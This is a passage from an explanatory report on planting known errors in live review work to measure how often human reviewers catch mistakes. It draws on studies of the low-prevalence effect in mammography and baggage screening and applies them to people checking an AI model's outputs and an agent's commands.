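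The effect also appears when experts do their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a Boston hospital's breast screening service let researchers add 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, to its normal work over nine months, one or two a week. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary of the study, reports that radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

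If half the outputs in a reviewer exam were wrong, the exam could easily produce a catch rate of 88% when reviewers caught 70% of errors on an ordinary day. This is a strong argument for seeding errors in live work instead of giving reviewers a separate exam.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell a target from a harmless item showed no clear change, but they wanted far more evidence before answering "yes" (g = 1.80). They therefore found fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms. The rarer the targets, the more evidence people wanted, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

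The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses, possibly because its task was fairly easy. All the participants in these studies were searching images, so the effect could differ in size for someone reading an alert or a compliance report.

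#### Whether seeding also improves detection

Since seeded errors make errors less rare, they might also help reviewers catch real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. When a quarter of the displays were extra ones with a known target, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, and false alarms did not increase. But when the students looked for two different letters and the extra displays contained only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. A company that seeds only fake invoices therefore shouldn't expect its analysts to get better at noticing stolen passwords.

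Chen and Howe had less success. They inserted known targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read every image and a third settle disagreements. In their more realistic experiment, seeding led readers to catch more targets but also to raise more false alarms, and it did not convincingly improve their ability to tell images with targets from those without. At the 2% rate that is practical in a live queue, the benefit would probably be smaller than in either study, so the better reason to seed errors is to measure how many reviewers catch.

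Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the answer after every case increased the shift towards "nothing there", probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the extra displays and recommend it especially for misses. A reviewer who accepts a seeded error should therefore be told at once, but doesn't need feedback after each routine case.

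### Objections to seeded errors

#### Seeded errors may be unlike real ones

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images containing artificial threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images to be flawed or unrealistic. The share was 65% when the system had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had used a bag. Some images, for example, showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide one.

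Imperfect seeds can still help measure how well reviewers catch real errors. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' scores on these threats predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so the link may not hold everywhere. A company can check its own seeds by comparing how often reviewers catch them with how often they catch real errors that later come to light. The seeds are too easy if, for example, reviewers catch 90% of them but only 40% of the real errors.

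High scores on seeded images also don't guarantee that the whole process works. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the artificial threats. IFSEC Global reports that undercover officers in the United States got mock weapons through checkpoints more than 70% of the time. The two figures come from different countries, and the second covers the whole checkpoint, not just one X-ray image. A security team could test its whole process by sending a fake invoice from outside the company and following it through the model, the routing rule, the analyst and the accounts department.

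#### Staff may learn to spot them

Reviewers may recognise a seeded error by an old date or a familiar supplier, without noticing what is wrong with it. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues replaced at least 10% of its images every year. A security team probably needs to replace its seeds much faster, because analysts remember a striking email and talk to each other. If reviewers catch a much higher share of seeds that have been in use for months than of new ones, they are recognising the old ones. Even with fresh seeds, the result probably overstates how many real errors reviewers catch, because people who suspect a test behave differently, as Pistillo and colleagues warn.

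#### Covert testing can damage trust

Analysts may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. A company can reduce this feeling by telling them that it seeds errors, but not which errors are seeded. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied knew about the monitoring. Chen and Howe also told their participants, reasoning that a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said the artificial threats made their work more engaging.

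Penalties are a greater threat to trust, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 artificial threats per person gave a reliability of 0.7 if the average detection rate was below 90%, so about 30% of the variation between people's scores was still due to chance. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By their formula, those levels would take roughly 170 and 390 threats. An analyst who checks 120 emails a day, 2% of them seeded, would take about two months to see 100 seeded emails and nearly eight months to see 390. Until then, the company can use the results to improve the review or offer someone training, but they are too uncertain to justify disciplining anyone.

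### When to test again

Seeding at a low rate can continue indefinitely, but some changes, most obviously a new model version, call for a full retest. *LAAF* notes that providers also change a model's safety layers and instructions after release, and that companies change the documents the model searches, so the system running a week after a test may differ from the one that passed. The company should first measure the new error rate and compare it with the thresholds above. It also needs new seeds, since reviewers who are good at catching the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

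Each new kind of case needs its own seeded errors. If a team that has only reviewed emails starts reviewing an agent's commands, its catch rate for emails doesn't show how well it will catch errors in commands. Until the company has collected enough realistic errors of the new kind, it can have a second person check a larger sample without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

The measured rates apply to the people who took the test, so if four of ten analysts have since left, the old 70% may not hold for the current team. A sharp rise in the number of outputs per shift can also make the old rate unreliable, even if nobody leaves. Detecting a fall to 50% takes 90 seeded errors, or four and a half weeks at the usual 20 a week, so the company might temporarily seed 40 a week after any of these changes.
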